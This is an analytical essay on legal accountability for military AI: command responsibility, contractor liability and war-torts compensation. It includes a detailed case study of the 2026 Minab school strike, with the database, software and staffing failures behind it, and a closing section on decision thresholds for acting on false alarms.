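Some lawyers want to apply command responsibility to machines because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because the commander can withdraw it, replace it or restrict where it operates. They also think that a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. In their view, it is enough that the machine did the prohibited act, such as attacking civilians, even though it had no guilty mind.

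Spadaro disagrees on both points. Commanders can withdraw or replace any weapon, even a rifle, so that power does not make a weapon a subordinate. When courts assess effective control, they look for signs such as the power to discipline and promote people. A commander cannot punish a machine or hand it over to prosecutors, and so could not perform two of the duties that Article 28 imposes. An excuse is also an exception for a person who would normally be capable of guilt, which a machine never is.

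The superior's liability depends on the subordinate's crime, so putting a human operator back in the chain does not necessarily make the superior liable. If the operator who attacked the bus had no guilty mind, the operator committed no crime, and the superior cannot be liable for the attack under Article 28.

Some lawyers have proposed changing the doctrine by amending the Rome Statute, negotiating a new treaty, or revising military manuals and penal codes until customary law changes. Spadaro opposes this because it could make anyone nominally in control of a weapon a criminal for mere negligence. She is right about the present law, but less convincing about reform. Article 28 of the statute already punishes commanders who should have known what their soldiers were doing, and it is not obviously less fair to punish a commander who should have read a weapon's test report. A separate offence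 of deploying a weapon without adequate checks would avoid treating the weapon as a soldier. American military law already punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, although a conviction carries much less stigma than one for a war crime.

The existing doctrine still gives commanders duties towards the people who operate and program the weapons. Spadaro explains that commanders may have to train operators to recognise malfunctions and switch the system off, limit where and for how long it runs, and obtain reports on its attacks. After the first bus, a commander might have to withdraw the weapon until engineers had corrected it. Proving that a commander failed in such duties is difficult even when all the subordinates are human. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who commanded a militia. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly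 because they found errors in how the trial judges had assessed the measures he took.

### Suppliers and the American contractor defences

Victims can sue a company without proving a crime. In the United States, which buys much of the world's military software, the outcome may depend on whether the government approved the feature that caused the harm.

The Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The court ruled that a supplier is protected from design-defect claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. An earlier case, *Yearsley* (1940), protects contractors who do what the government validly authorised.

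Some lower courts had gone much further, dismissing almost any claim that arose from combat under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in April 2026 with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb there that killed five people and wounded 17. The army blamed Fluor mainly for failing to supervise him. The court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's claim go ahead, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged negligence.

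AI suppliers may find these defences less useful than helicopter makers do. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The supplier generally remains liable for omitting a safety feature, because it could have included one and still fulfilled the contract. A contract for warning software might require it to recognise 99 per cent of missiles without specifying which patterns in the data it should use. If the software learns a rule that confuses falling debris with missiles, the company can hardly claim that the government specified that rule. Stock products generally get no protection either, which could matter for the commercial models that Hegseth wants the Pentagon to adopt quickly. A company that disclosed the error to a general who approved the system anyway would have a better defence.

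Foreign civilians face a higher barrier. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defects in its design. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court held that the government was immune, whether or not the crew had been negligent, because the claim arose from combat in time of war. It held that the manufacturers were protected because neither they nor the government owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directed force.

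The judges reasoned that Congress did not want sailors worrying about lawsuits during a battle. That is a good reason to protect the crew, but it hardly applies to an engineer who had months to test a display. It is unclear how much of *Koohi* remains good law after *Hencely*. A manufacturer could argue that firing at the airliner was the military's own decision, and the families could answer that the military never asked for a defective display.

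Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that such lawsuits would let state courts scrutinize military decisions. Congress could restore a broad immunity, as it has for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or limit protection to companies that followed specific orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices. Higher prices would have some benefit if safer software became cheaper to insure, because the Pentagon would then have a financial reason to choose it.

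### Compensation without fault

Most of these routes require proof that somebody was at fault, and criminal trials do not necessarily bring victims any money. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault and allow victims to claim compensation.

| Defendant | Test | Obstacle when a machine is involved | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that attacks by mistake | A use of force that was unreasonable or, on the strict view, simply mistaken | Evidence of training and testing is secret; the court needs the state's consent | Reparations, usually to the injured state |
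| Operator or commander | Intent and knowledge; recklessness under some rules | The person knew an error rate but did not expect this attack to hit civilians | Criminal punishment |
| Leader accused of aggression | Control over the state's actions, and knowledge of the facts that made the attack illegal | The leader believed the alarm or signed the order long before | Criminal punishment |
| Superior under Article 28 | Control of subordinates who committed a crime, actual or presumed knowledge, and failure to act | A machine is not a subordinate and cannot have a guilty mind | Criminal punishment |
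| Supplier in an American court | Negligence or a defect that the government did not order or approve | Learned behaviour is hard to trace to a fault; combat defences may bar foreign victims | Damages to the victim |
| State under a "war torts" treaty | A serious violation of humanitarian law by an autonomous weapon, whatever anyone intended | No such treaty exists | Compensation |

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed war torts in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money. She compared autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which unintentionally injured so many people that tort law had to develop. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm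 from lawful attacks. This removed an oddity of the original version, under which the victim of a machine might be compensated but the victim of an identical mistake by a pilot would not.

Governments have accepted strict liability for another dangerous technology. A 1972 treaty makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars under the treaty and other rules. The Soviet Union paid three million without admitting liability.

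No such treaty covers autonomous weapons, so compensation for military mistakes remains largely a matter of diplomacy. In 1996, almost eight years after the airliner was shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on board, as part of a settlement in which it did not accept legal responsibility.

A rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. That is a good reason to keep criminal law for people who act intentionally or recklessly, but it doesn't justify leaving other victims without compensation. A more serious limitation is that war torts would work best after a contained mistake, such as the sinking of State B's two warships, and then only if the treaty covered losses outside an existing war. If State B had already fired back, neither government would be likely to pay until the war was over. Rivals could agree beforehand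 that whichever of them attacked by mistake would admit it within hours, switch the system off and pay a fixed sum for each death. This would give the victim's government an alternative to weigh against retaliation.

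## Tracing accountability through an organisation: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, but by November the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Analysts, planners and commanders all handled the target, as did software from a private company, and each of these people, like the company, can blame someone else.

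The Pentagon began an investigation in March and has not published it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg for two articles: *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which ran in the Los Angeles Times in June, and the longer *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), from September. These officials know the evidence, but they may also want to protect their own part of the military, and outsiders can't check what they say.

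The number of dead is uncertain because nearly all the figures come from Iranian officials. They told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives Iranian claims of 168 to 180 and quotes an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who doubted them because they had no independent confirmation. UN investigators later put the toll at at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Because the later figures are lower, "more than 150" is the safest estimate.

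The table separates what outsiders can confirm from what rests on the officials' word.

| When | What happened | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the military compound | Established from commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | The school has painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Established from a satellite image |
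| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Reported from the inquiry |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, and nobody corrects the database | Reported from the inquiry |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cuts its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent | Reported by people with direct knowledge |
| Late February 2026 | Planners finalise more than 1,000 targets in a hurry | Reported from the inquiry |
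| Late February 2026 | The site emerges from the Maven software as a recommended first-day target | Reported from the inquiry; Maven's share of the blame is disputed |
| Late February 2026 | Centcom approves the target | Reported; no published account names the person who approved it |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Established; American responsibility is well supported but not officially admitted |

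The provincial governor said the missiles arrived at 10.45 am, an hour after the war began (Amnesty International, *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

### A school listed as a naval base

The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets, as Just Security notes. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found no evidence of military use of the school itself, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Zand told Fox News that the pupils were the children of IRGC sailors and that Iran was using civilians as shields. She may be right about the pupils, but their parents' service would not make the school a military target.

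The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 told one other person, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cites. The written remark never reached MIDB, the database from which the United States develops its targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter corrections by hand. American doctrine treats it as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. One uncorrected entry could therefore put the school on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

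The Pentagon had known for years that MIDB was unreliable. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the database's "long-standing deficiencies". A more automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some of the data on targets in Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to correct it. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military set out to update several thousand old entries, and updating the most important ones took more than a year. The military therefore knew how to correct such a list and that the work would take more than a few days.

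According to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. Bloomberg's sources describe only an old classification that nobody corrected. Both accounts could be true if a report about a commander drew attention to a site that the database already listed as a base. In that case, the error would be harder to excuse than an uncorrected classification alone, because somebody had considered the site recently and still missed the playground.

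### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted its first strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had only days to assess and approve the target list because negotiations had collapsed shortly beforehand, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings in The New Indian Express.

The planners worked at U.S. Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, and used the Maven Smart System. Maven began as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in images. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, a Centcom official said in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, the first time the American military had publicly linked it to particular strikes. The present version, made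 by Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and lets staff plan a strike on one screen. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it can suggest targets, rank them and help choose the weapons.

Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, and Maven did much of that work in minutes. The Minab site was entered under its old classification, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials on the inquiry say some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they did. If so, this was a kind of automation bias that the aircraft-recognition surveys could not test, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning.

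Centcom had also lost most of the staff who worked to reduce the danger to civilians. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that mapped the civilians around a target and suggested ways to attack it that were less dangerous to them. Wes Bryant, a former adviser to the programme, told ProPublica that the military was finally getting serious about the problem. Hegseth then cut these teams to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Centcom's team from ten to one.

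No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake. That uncertainty is reasonable, because the team might have used the same database as everyone else. However, the team would at least have been looking for schools as it mapped the civilians near the target.

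Other people also looked at the target. In American practice, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders examine a target before a strike, and Albergotti's sources would have expected another check in the last day or two. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but nobody has established whether anyone did. Confidence in the classification stayed high, according to The New Indian Express. That is unsurprising if every reviewer relied on the same entry, because a lawyer who approves a strike after reading "naval facility" adds no evidence that the classification is correct.

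The United States chose the date of the attack, so it largely chose the tempo too. It had a military reason to hit ships and missile launchers before Iran could use them. But buildings can't move, and waiting until the following week to strike those that were doubtful targets would have made very little military difference.

### People, data, software or leaders

Albergotti reported in March that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In their view, analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, which Reuters had found by scanning Iranian business listings. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

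He is probably right about where the mistake began. The changes are harder to describe as subtle, because they included a football pitch and at least one analyst noticed them. His claim about AI also concerns software that somebody might have used. Centcom had Maven, which could use language models to search documents, but the school stayed on the list.

Other officials stress that the databases were unconnected. This explains how the remark got lost, but the explanation is incomplete, because a database stays out of date only as long as people put off repairing it. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave more weight to over-reliance on AI than Albergotti's sources had. The two accounts are compatible, since analysts can make a mistake and software can then make their colleagues less likely to look for it.

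Human Rights Watch puts more of the blame on leadership. *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) argues that Hegseth's public contempt for "stupid rules of engagement" affected what lawyers, analysts and commanders thought their superiors expected of them. That is plausible, but it would be very hard to show that a press conference remark made a particular reviewer less careful. The staffing cuts and the compressed timetable are better evidence against the leadership, because they left fewer people and less time for the checks on this list.

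The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". In its view, American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission did not favour Tehran, since the same report accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files.

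A finding of recklessness requires that somebody knew about the risk. The analyst knew that the building had changed, but presumably not that anyone would attack it seven years later. Whoever approved the strike knew that missiles would hit the building, but apparently thought it was a naval facility. Perhaps no single person had enough information to save the school, although the organisation as a whole did.

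Senior people could have known about more general problems: the database was old, the target list was long, time was short, and most of the civilian-harm specialists had gone. Anyone who knew all this had good reason to think that some target on the list was wrong, even without knowing which. That is the strongest basis for the mission's finding, and it applies more to the people who set up the campaign than to those who handled the Minab file.

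### What each person had to answer for

The analyst who made the remark in 2019 did much of what the job required and deserves little blame, though it is worth asking why the remark went into that tool and whether the analyst had any power to correct MIDB. The staff who later reviewed the building have more to explain. If they saw the playground and left the entry alone because corrections were somebody else's job, they share the fault with whoever divided the work that way. If they saw only old images, they could not have known the entry was wrong.

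The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both MIDB and its replacement. Its managers knew that analysts were writing remarks in systems with no link to the targeting database. They could have connected the systems or, more cheaply, paid a few people to copy the remarks into the database. An agency spokesperson told Bloomberg that its analysts draw on all sources and work closely with the commands, but this does not explain why a remark about a school did not reach the database for seven years.

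Centcom's planners had the last good opportunity to ask for a new photograph, but they also had a deadline they did not set and software that many of their superiors wanted them to use. They should answer for relying on Maven for a check it did not perform, but their superiors should answer for more, because it was the superiors' job to find out what Maven checked and to tell the staff.

Under American doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike a target, so Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, is answerable for the target list even if he never heard of Minab. He could insist on target vetting, an optional step in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step before the first day of a campaign. Bloomberg reports that Centcom did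 vet targets before the war. Cooper therefore has to explain either why vetting left out the school or why it failed to expose the mistake.

Cooper also ordered the investigation and sensibly appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted the report in April, but it was still under review at Centcom in June. A commander should not decide when an inquiry into his own headquarters is finished.

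Hegseth knew that he was cutting the civilian-harm teams, and he could have replaced them with some other check before a war. He owes an explanation for not doing so, whether or not the teams would have noticed the school. Trump had no reason to know about one building in Minab, but he did decide when the war would start. If someone told him that the timetable left too little time for checking, he accepted the risk, but if nobody dared to tell him, his advisers are accountable for that.

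The crew that launched the missiles probably had only coordinates and a time, so although they were physically closest to the deaths, they had the least chance of preventing them.

### What suppliers could see and refuse

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. This resembles the case of the sensor that nobody tested in fog because the air force and the manufacturer each thought the other had done it.

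Palantir may have been well placed to notice the misunderstanding. It employs several former senior military officials, some of whom work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If these employees knew that planners were counting on Maven to catch old intelligence, they should have corrected the planners. No public evidence shows whether they knew.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that other entries were wrong too. Its later addition does not prove that Palantir was at fault for not adding it sooner. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies would then be afraid to make repairs. It would be fairer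 to ask whether Centcom had requested such a check before the war, or whether Palantir had offered one.

Albergotti reports that Maven also draws on other companies' large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. That makes Palantir an integrator, a company that joins a customer's data to several suppliers' products. The developer of a language model knows roughly how often the model makes mistakes, but may never learn which classified documents it summarised or which strike they supported. The officer using Maven sees the sources combined on one screen and cannot easily tell which are old. The integrator understands how the parts connect better than either the developer or the officer, so it should have to tell users in writing what the combined system does not check.

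Anthropic had barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and the company refused. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March, and the first court rulings were mixed.

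The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should determine how the armed forces use their tools. It also did not want to depend on software whose maker might object during an operation. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

The Pentagon has a good point about who should make military policy, since voters cannot remove a company's directors. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable for some task has a responsibility to say so and may reasonably decline to sell it for that task. Allowing the customer "any lawful use" does not make the product more reliable.

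Anthropic's two restrictions, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not have protected the school, because the target was foreign and people reviewed and approved it. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude handled the Minab file. The dispute was about the most alarming uses of AI, but this mistake occurred during a use that both sides accepted. Contract terms for ordinary decision support might have been more useful. They could require the software to show the date of every image and keep a copy of each summary it produced, and require the customer to tell suppliers about serious failures.

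### What had followed by December 2026

The Pentagon has published nothing from its inquiry, as far as press reports show. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials close to the inquiry had said it was nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon still called it ongoing. Trump said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. No punishment of any officer appears to have been made public.

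A separate intelligence review also stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report of the delay in July. The Russian state outlet Sputnik gives more detail from the same report in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Two assessments had confirmed within a week that the United States was responsible, but the Pentagon never authorised a third to look for the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which usually does that work, would have been investigating an error in its own database, so even a prompt review would have needed an independent check.

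Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the report. In June, senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released information on Minab and other operations (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October.

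The House's version of the bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could put off that deadline by not completing the report, so a fixed date would be harder to avoid. Negotiators were still working on the final bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, so neither provision was yet law.

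In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. In one of them, he blamed the Minab deaths on Hegseth's dismantling of safeguards that Congress had required by law (CBS News, *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*). Hegseth called the effort a "farce". The House then voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Massie was the only Republican to vote against this. Many of his colleagues were unhappy with the war but did not think Hegseth's conduct justified impeachment.

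That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committees can then call witnesses and demand documents whether or not the Pentagon considers its inquiry finished.

The Pentagon was much more open about the Kabul strike. It admitted the mistake in less than three weeks, and an Air Force general presented the findings of his inquiry about two months after the strike. Nobody was punished, and The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) objected to that in its title. But the families received an explanation of sorts, and the Pentagon got its civilian-harm teams. Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, but the families in Minab have had neither an explanation nor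 an admission.

### Which safeguards would have caught the mistake

Three proposals often come up after an accident like this one: a named officer who must approve each target and can refuse, a record made at the time of what that officer saw and why the officer approved, and a check on the age of the data. Senators have been drafting rules for military AI, though Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, think the bills leave important gaps in civilian protection. The Minab case is a good test of what each proposal could do.

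| Where the mistake could have stopped | Named officer | Decision record | Check on data age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remark stays in an unconnected tool | Yes, if someone had to answer every remark about the site | No, since the remark was already a record | No |
| Later reviews leave the entry unchanged | Perhaps | Perhaps, if reviewers had to describe what they saw | No |
| Planners put the site on the list using old images | Perhaps | Unlikely | Yes |
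| Staff count on Maven to flag old intelligence | Yes, if someone had to confirm what it checked | Only afterwards | Yes |
| Civilian-harm specialists do not review the site | Perhaps, if someone had to approve leaving them out | Only afterwards | No |
| A commander approves the strike | Only with enough time per target | Only afterwards | Yes, if it blocks approval |

Checking the age of the data would have been the most direct remedy. Planners were using seven-year-old images, according to the New York Times report that Bloomberg cites. A rule could have kept every building off the first-day list until somebody had compared the image on file with one taken in the previous 90 days. That comparison would have shown the new walls and the playground. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could have made the comparison for the whole list in a day, although collecting some of the images might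 have taken longer.

Such a rule has to measure the age of the evidence that the target is military. Staff reviewed the school several times after 2019, so software that used the date of the last review would have treated the entry as fairly recent. A new report about a commander's movements would also have made the file look recent, although it contained no information about what the building was. The rule should also block the target until someone acts. If 600 of 1,000 targets only carried a warning, a commander with two days left might dismiss all 600 warnings at once.

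Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also search public maps and business listings for each target. In June, the Pentagon announced a project of this kind that uses AI agents. An enemy could respond by labelling a barracks as a school, so if a listing suggests that a target is a civilian site, the software should refer the target to a person rather than remove it automatically.

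A decision record would probably not have saved anyone on 28 February. It might have made a reviewer pause to write down a reason, but people in a hurry just write "confirmed". Afterwards, though, investigators could have used it to see which image each reviewer opened, how long they looked at it, and whether Maven displayed the image's date. That would have settled much of the argument between Palantir and the officials who blame over-reliance on its product. But the Pentagon could keep such a record secret, as it has its report, so an outside body such as a congressional committee should receive a copy automatically.

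Naming an officer as accountable helps only if that officer has time to examine each target. If one commander signs for 1,000 targets in a day, the signature means very little. Fifty officers with 20 targets each could spend 24 minutes on every target in an eight-hour shift. Each officer would also need the authority to remove a target from the list without asking permission, and some assurance that doing so would not damage their career, because otherwise the army would only be deciding in advance whom to blame.

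Those fifty officers would still be working to somebody else's timetable. Whoever sets the number of targets and the date should therefore also have to sign a written statement of which checks the timetable leaves out. In February, the signer would have had to state that much of the target data was old and that one civilian-harm specialist remained at Centcom, and could not later have blamed the mistake on an analyst in 2019.

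## Weighing errors and deciding who bears the risk

When a timetable leaves out checks, the official who signs off on omitting them accepts a risk, mostly on behalf of other people. To decide whether to accept it, the official has to compare the risk of acting on a false alarm with the risk of failing to act on a real attack. Each risk is the probability of the mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause, and most precautions against one mistake make the other more likely.

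### When a warning justifies acting

Let p be the probability that an attack is real. C(false) is the harm done by acting when there is no attack, and C(miss) is the harm that acting would have prevented when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false), and the expected cost of holding back is p × C(miss). Leaders should therefore act only when holding back would cost more:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)

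Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > C(false) ÷ (C(false) + C(miss))

If missing an attack and acting on a false alarm would be equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability that the attack is real. It falls to 10 per cent if missing an attack would be nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, and rises to 90 per cent if acting on a false alarm would be nine times as bad.

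Leaders can easily overestimate C(miss) by counting deaths that a launch would not prevent. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill ten million people, and launching missiles immediately would save 100,000 of them by destroying weapons the enemy had held back. C(miss) is then 100,000. If a mistaken launch would also kill ten million people, the threshold is 99 per cent. Leaders who counted all ten million deaths as C(miss) would get a threshold of 50 per cent, and might launch on much weaker evidence.

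### How much one warning proves

In an illustrative example, a warning system checks for an attack every hour, and the chance of an attack is one in a million per check. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. It would average slightly less than one false alarm a year.

In 100 million checks, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. A single warning would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of being real (99 out of 10,099), much like an alarm from the Phalanx gun in a quiet strait.

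A second sensor of the same quality that fails independently of the first would confirm 98 of the 99 real warnings but only one of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore about 99 per cent.

The improvement depends almost entirely on the sensors' independence. Some false alarms may come from a fault that affects both sensors, such as a shared computer or the same reflected sunlight:

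| Share of false alarms caused by a common fault | Chance that an attack is real when both sensors report it |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

For this reason, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats sources that depend on each other as a single source. An army that buys a second sensor should spend some of the budget finding out what could make both sensors fail together.

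Real warning systems have produced many more minor alarms than this one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch. Its *Appendix and Supplement* reports that American officers held between 43 and 255 "missile display conferences" a year from 1977 to 1983 to assess possible threats. More serious conferences, which usually followed confirmation by a second kind of sensor, happened twice in some years and never in others. No American alarm is known to have reached the next stage, where the president would decide whether to launch.

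That filter was weaker in a crisis. Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. High political tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor. NORAD would also have treated a sensor presumed lost to enemy action as a sign of attack, so a badly timed breakdown could have been taken as confirmation of one.

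Tension is evidence of an attack, because countries are more likely to attack in a crisis. But giving it as much weight as the second sensor in the example would raise the estimated chance of attack from one in a million per hour to about one in 100. Over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, that adds up to more than 95 per cent. Even people who think the world was lucky in 1962 rarely put the danger that high.

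### What an extra minute is worth

Suppose each mistake would cost a million lives, so the threshold is 50 per cent. After one warning from the illustrative system, leaders could act immediately, do nothing, or wait a minute for the second sensor:

| Response to one warning | Expected deaths from error |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 990,000 |
| Do nothing | 9,800 |
| Wait a minute and act only if an independent sensor confirms the attack | 200 |

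Without the extra minute, the best choice is to do nothing, so the minute saves about 9,600 lives on average. If the attack is real, delay reduces the number of lives that acting could save. But even if it halved that number, waiting would lead to about 5,000 expected deaths, still fewer than doing nothing would. If the sensors always shared the same faults, however, the second reading would add no information and the extra minute would save no lives.

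The value of an extra minute also depends on how much time leaders already have. Barrett and colleagues estimate that unclear readings take about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve. If officers clear them at a steady rate, 42 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved after three minutes, but only about 1 per cent after 15. Officers would therefore clear about a tenth of all false alarms in the fourth minute, but very few in the sixteenth.

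They estimate that American leaders would have 8 to 25 minutes to decide after a warning of land-based missiles, which is longer than Lowther and McGiffin estimate. After a warning of a submarine launch, leaders would have between zero and about five and a half minutes. An extra minute would be most valuable in the submarine case, but it would also be hardest to gain there.

Waiting can provide evidence even when no new signal arrives. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. On 26 November 1941, American naval intelligence judged that Japan's aircraft carriers were in home waters, and it intercepted no more of their radio signals before the attack on 7 December. Analysts misread this silence. American commanders in Hawaii had written in March that a fast raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence, so each silent day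 should have made an attack there look somewhat more likely.

In the model, an analyst alerts leaders now only if waiting would not lower the expected loss, allowing for the time leaders need to respond. The model also assumes that the attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. This simplification is tolerable for deciding when to put a fleet on guard, but it would be disastrous for deciding whether to launch missiles, because it leaves out the possibility that there will be no war unless the defender starts one.

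### Why irreversible acts need more certainty

A warning that justifies one response may not justify another. Dispersing bombers because of a false alarm wastes fuel and may worry the enemy, but failing to disperse them before a real attack could mean losing them all. If that loss would be 999 times as bad as a needless dispersal, the threshold for dispersing is a 0.1 per cent chance of attack, so a warning with a 1 per cent chance of being real is enough. The same warning would fall far short of justifying a nuclear launch.

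Irreversible actions have a higher C(false) because nobody can limit the harm after discovering the mistake. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled once fired, as NTI's *Three steps avert accidental nuclear war* points out, whereas bomber crews can turn back.

The threshold rule also compares acting now with never acting. Leaders who can still act tomorrow have a third option, waiting, which may be best even when the probability is above the threshold. At 99 per cent, launching still has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake, which a country with survivable forces could avoid by waiting.

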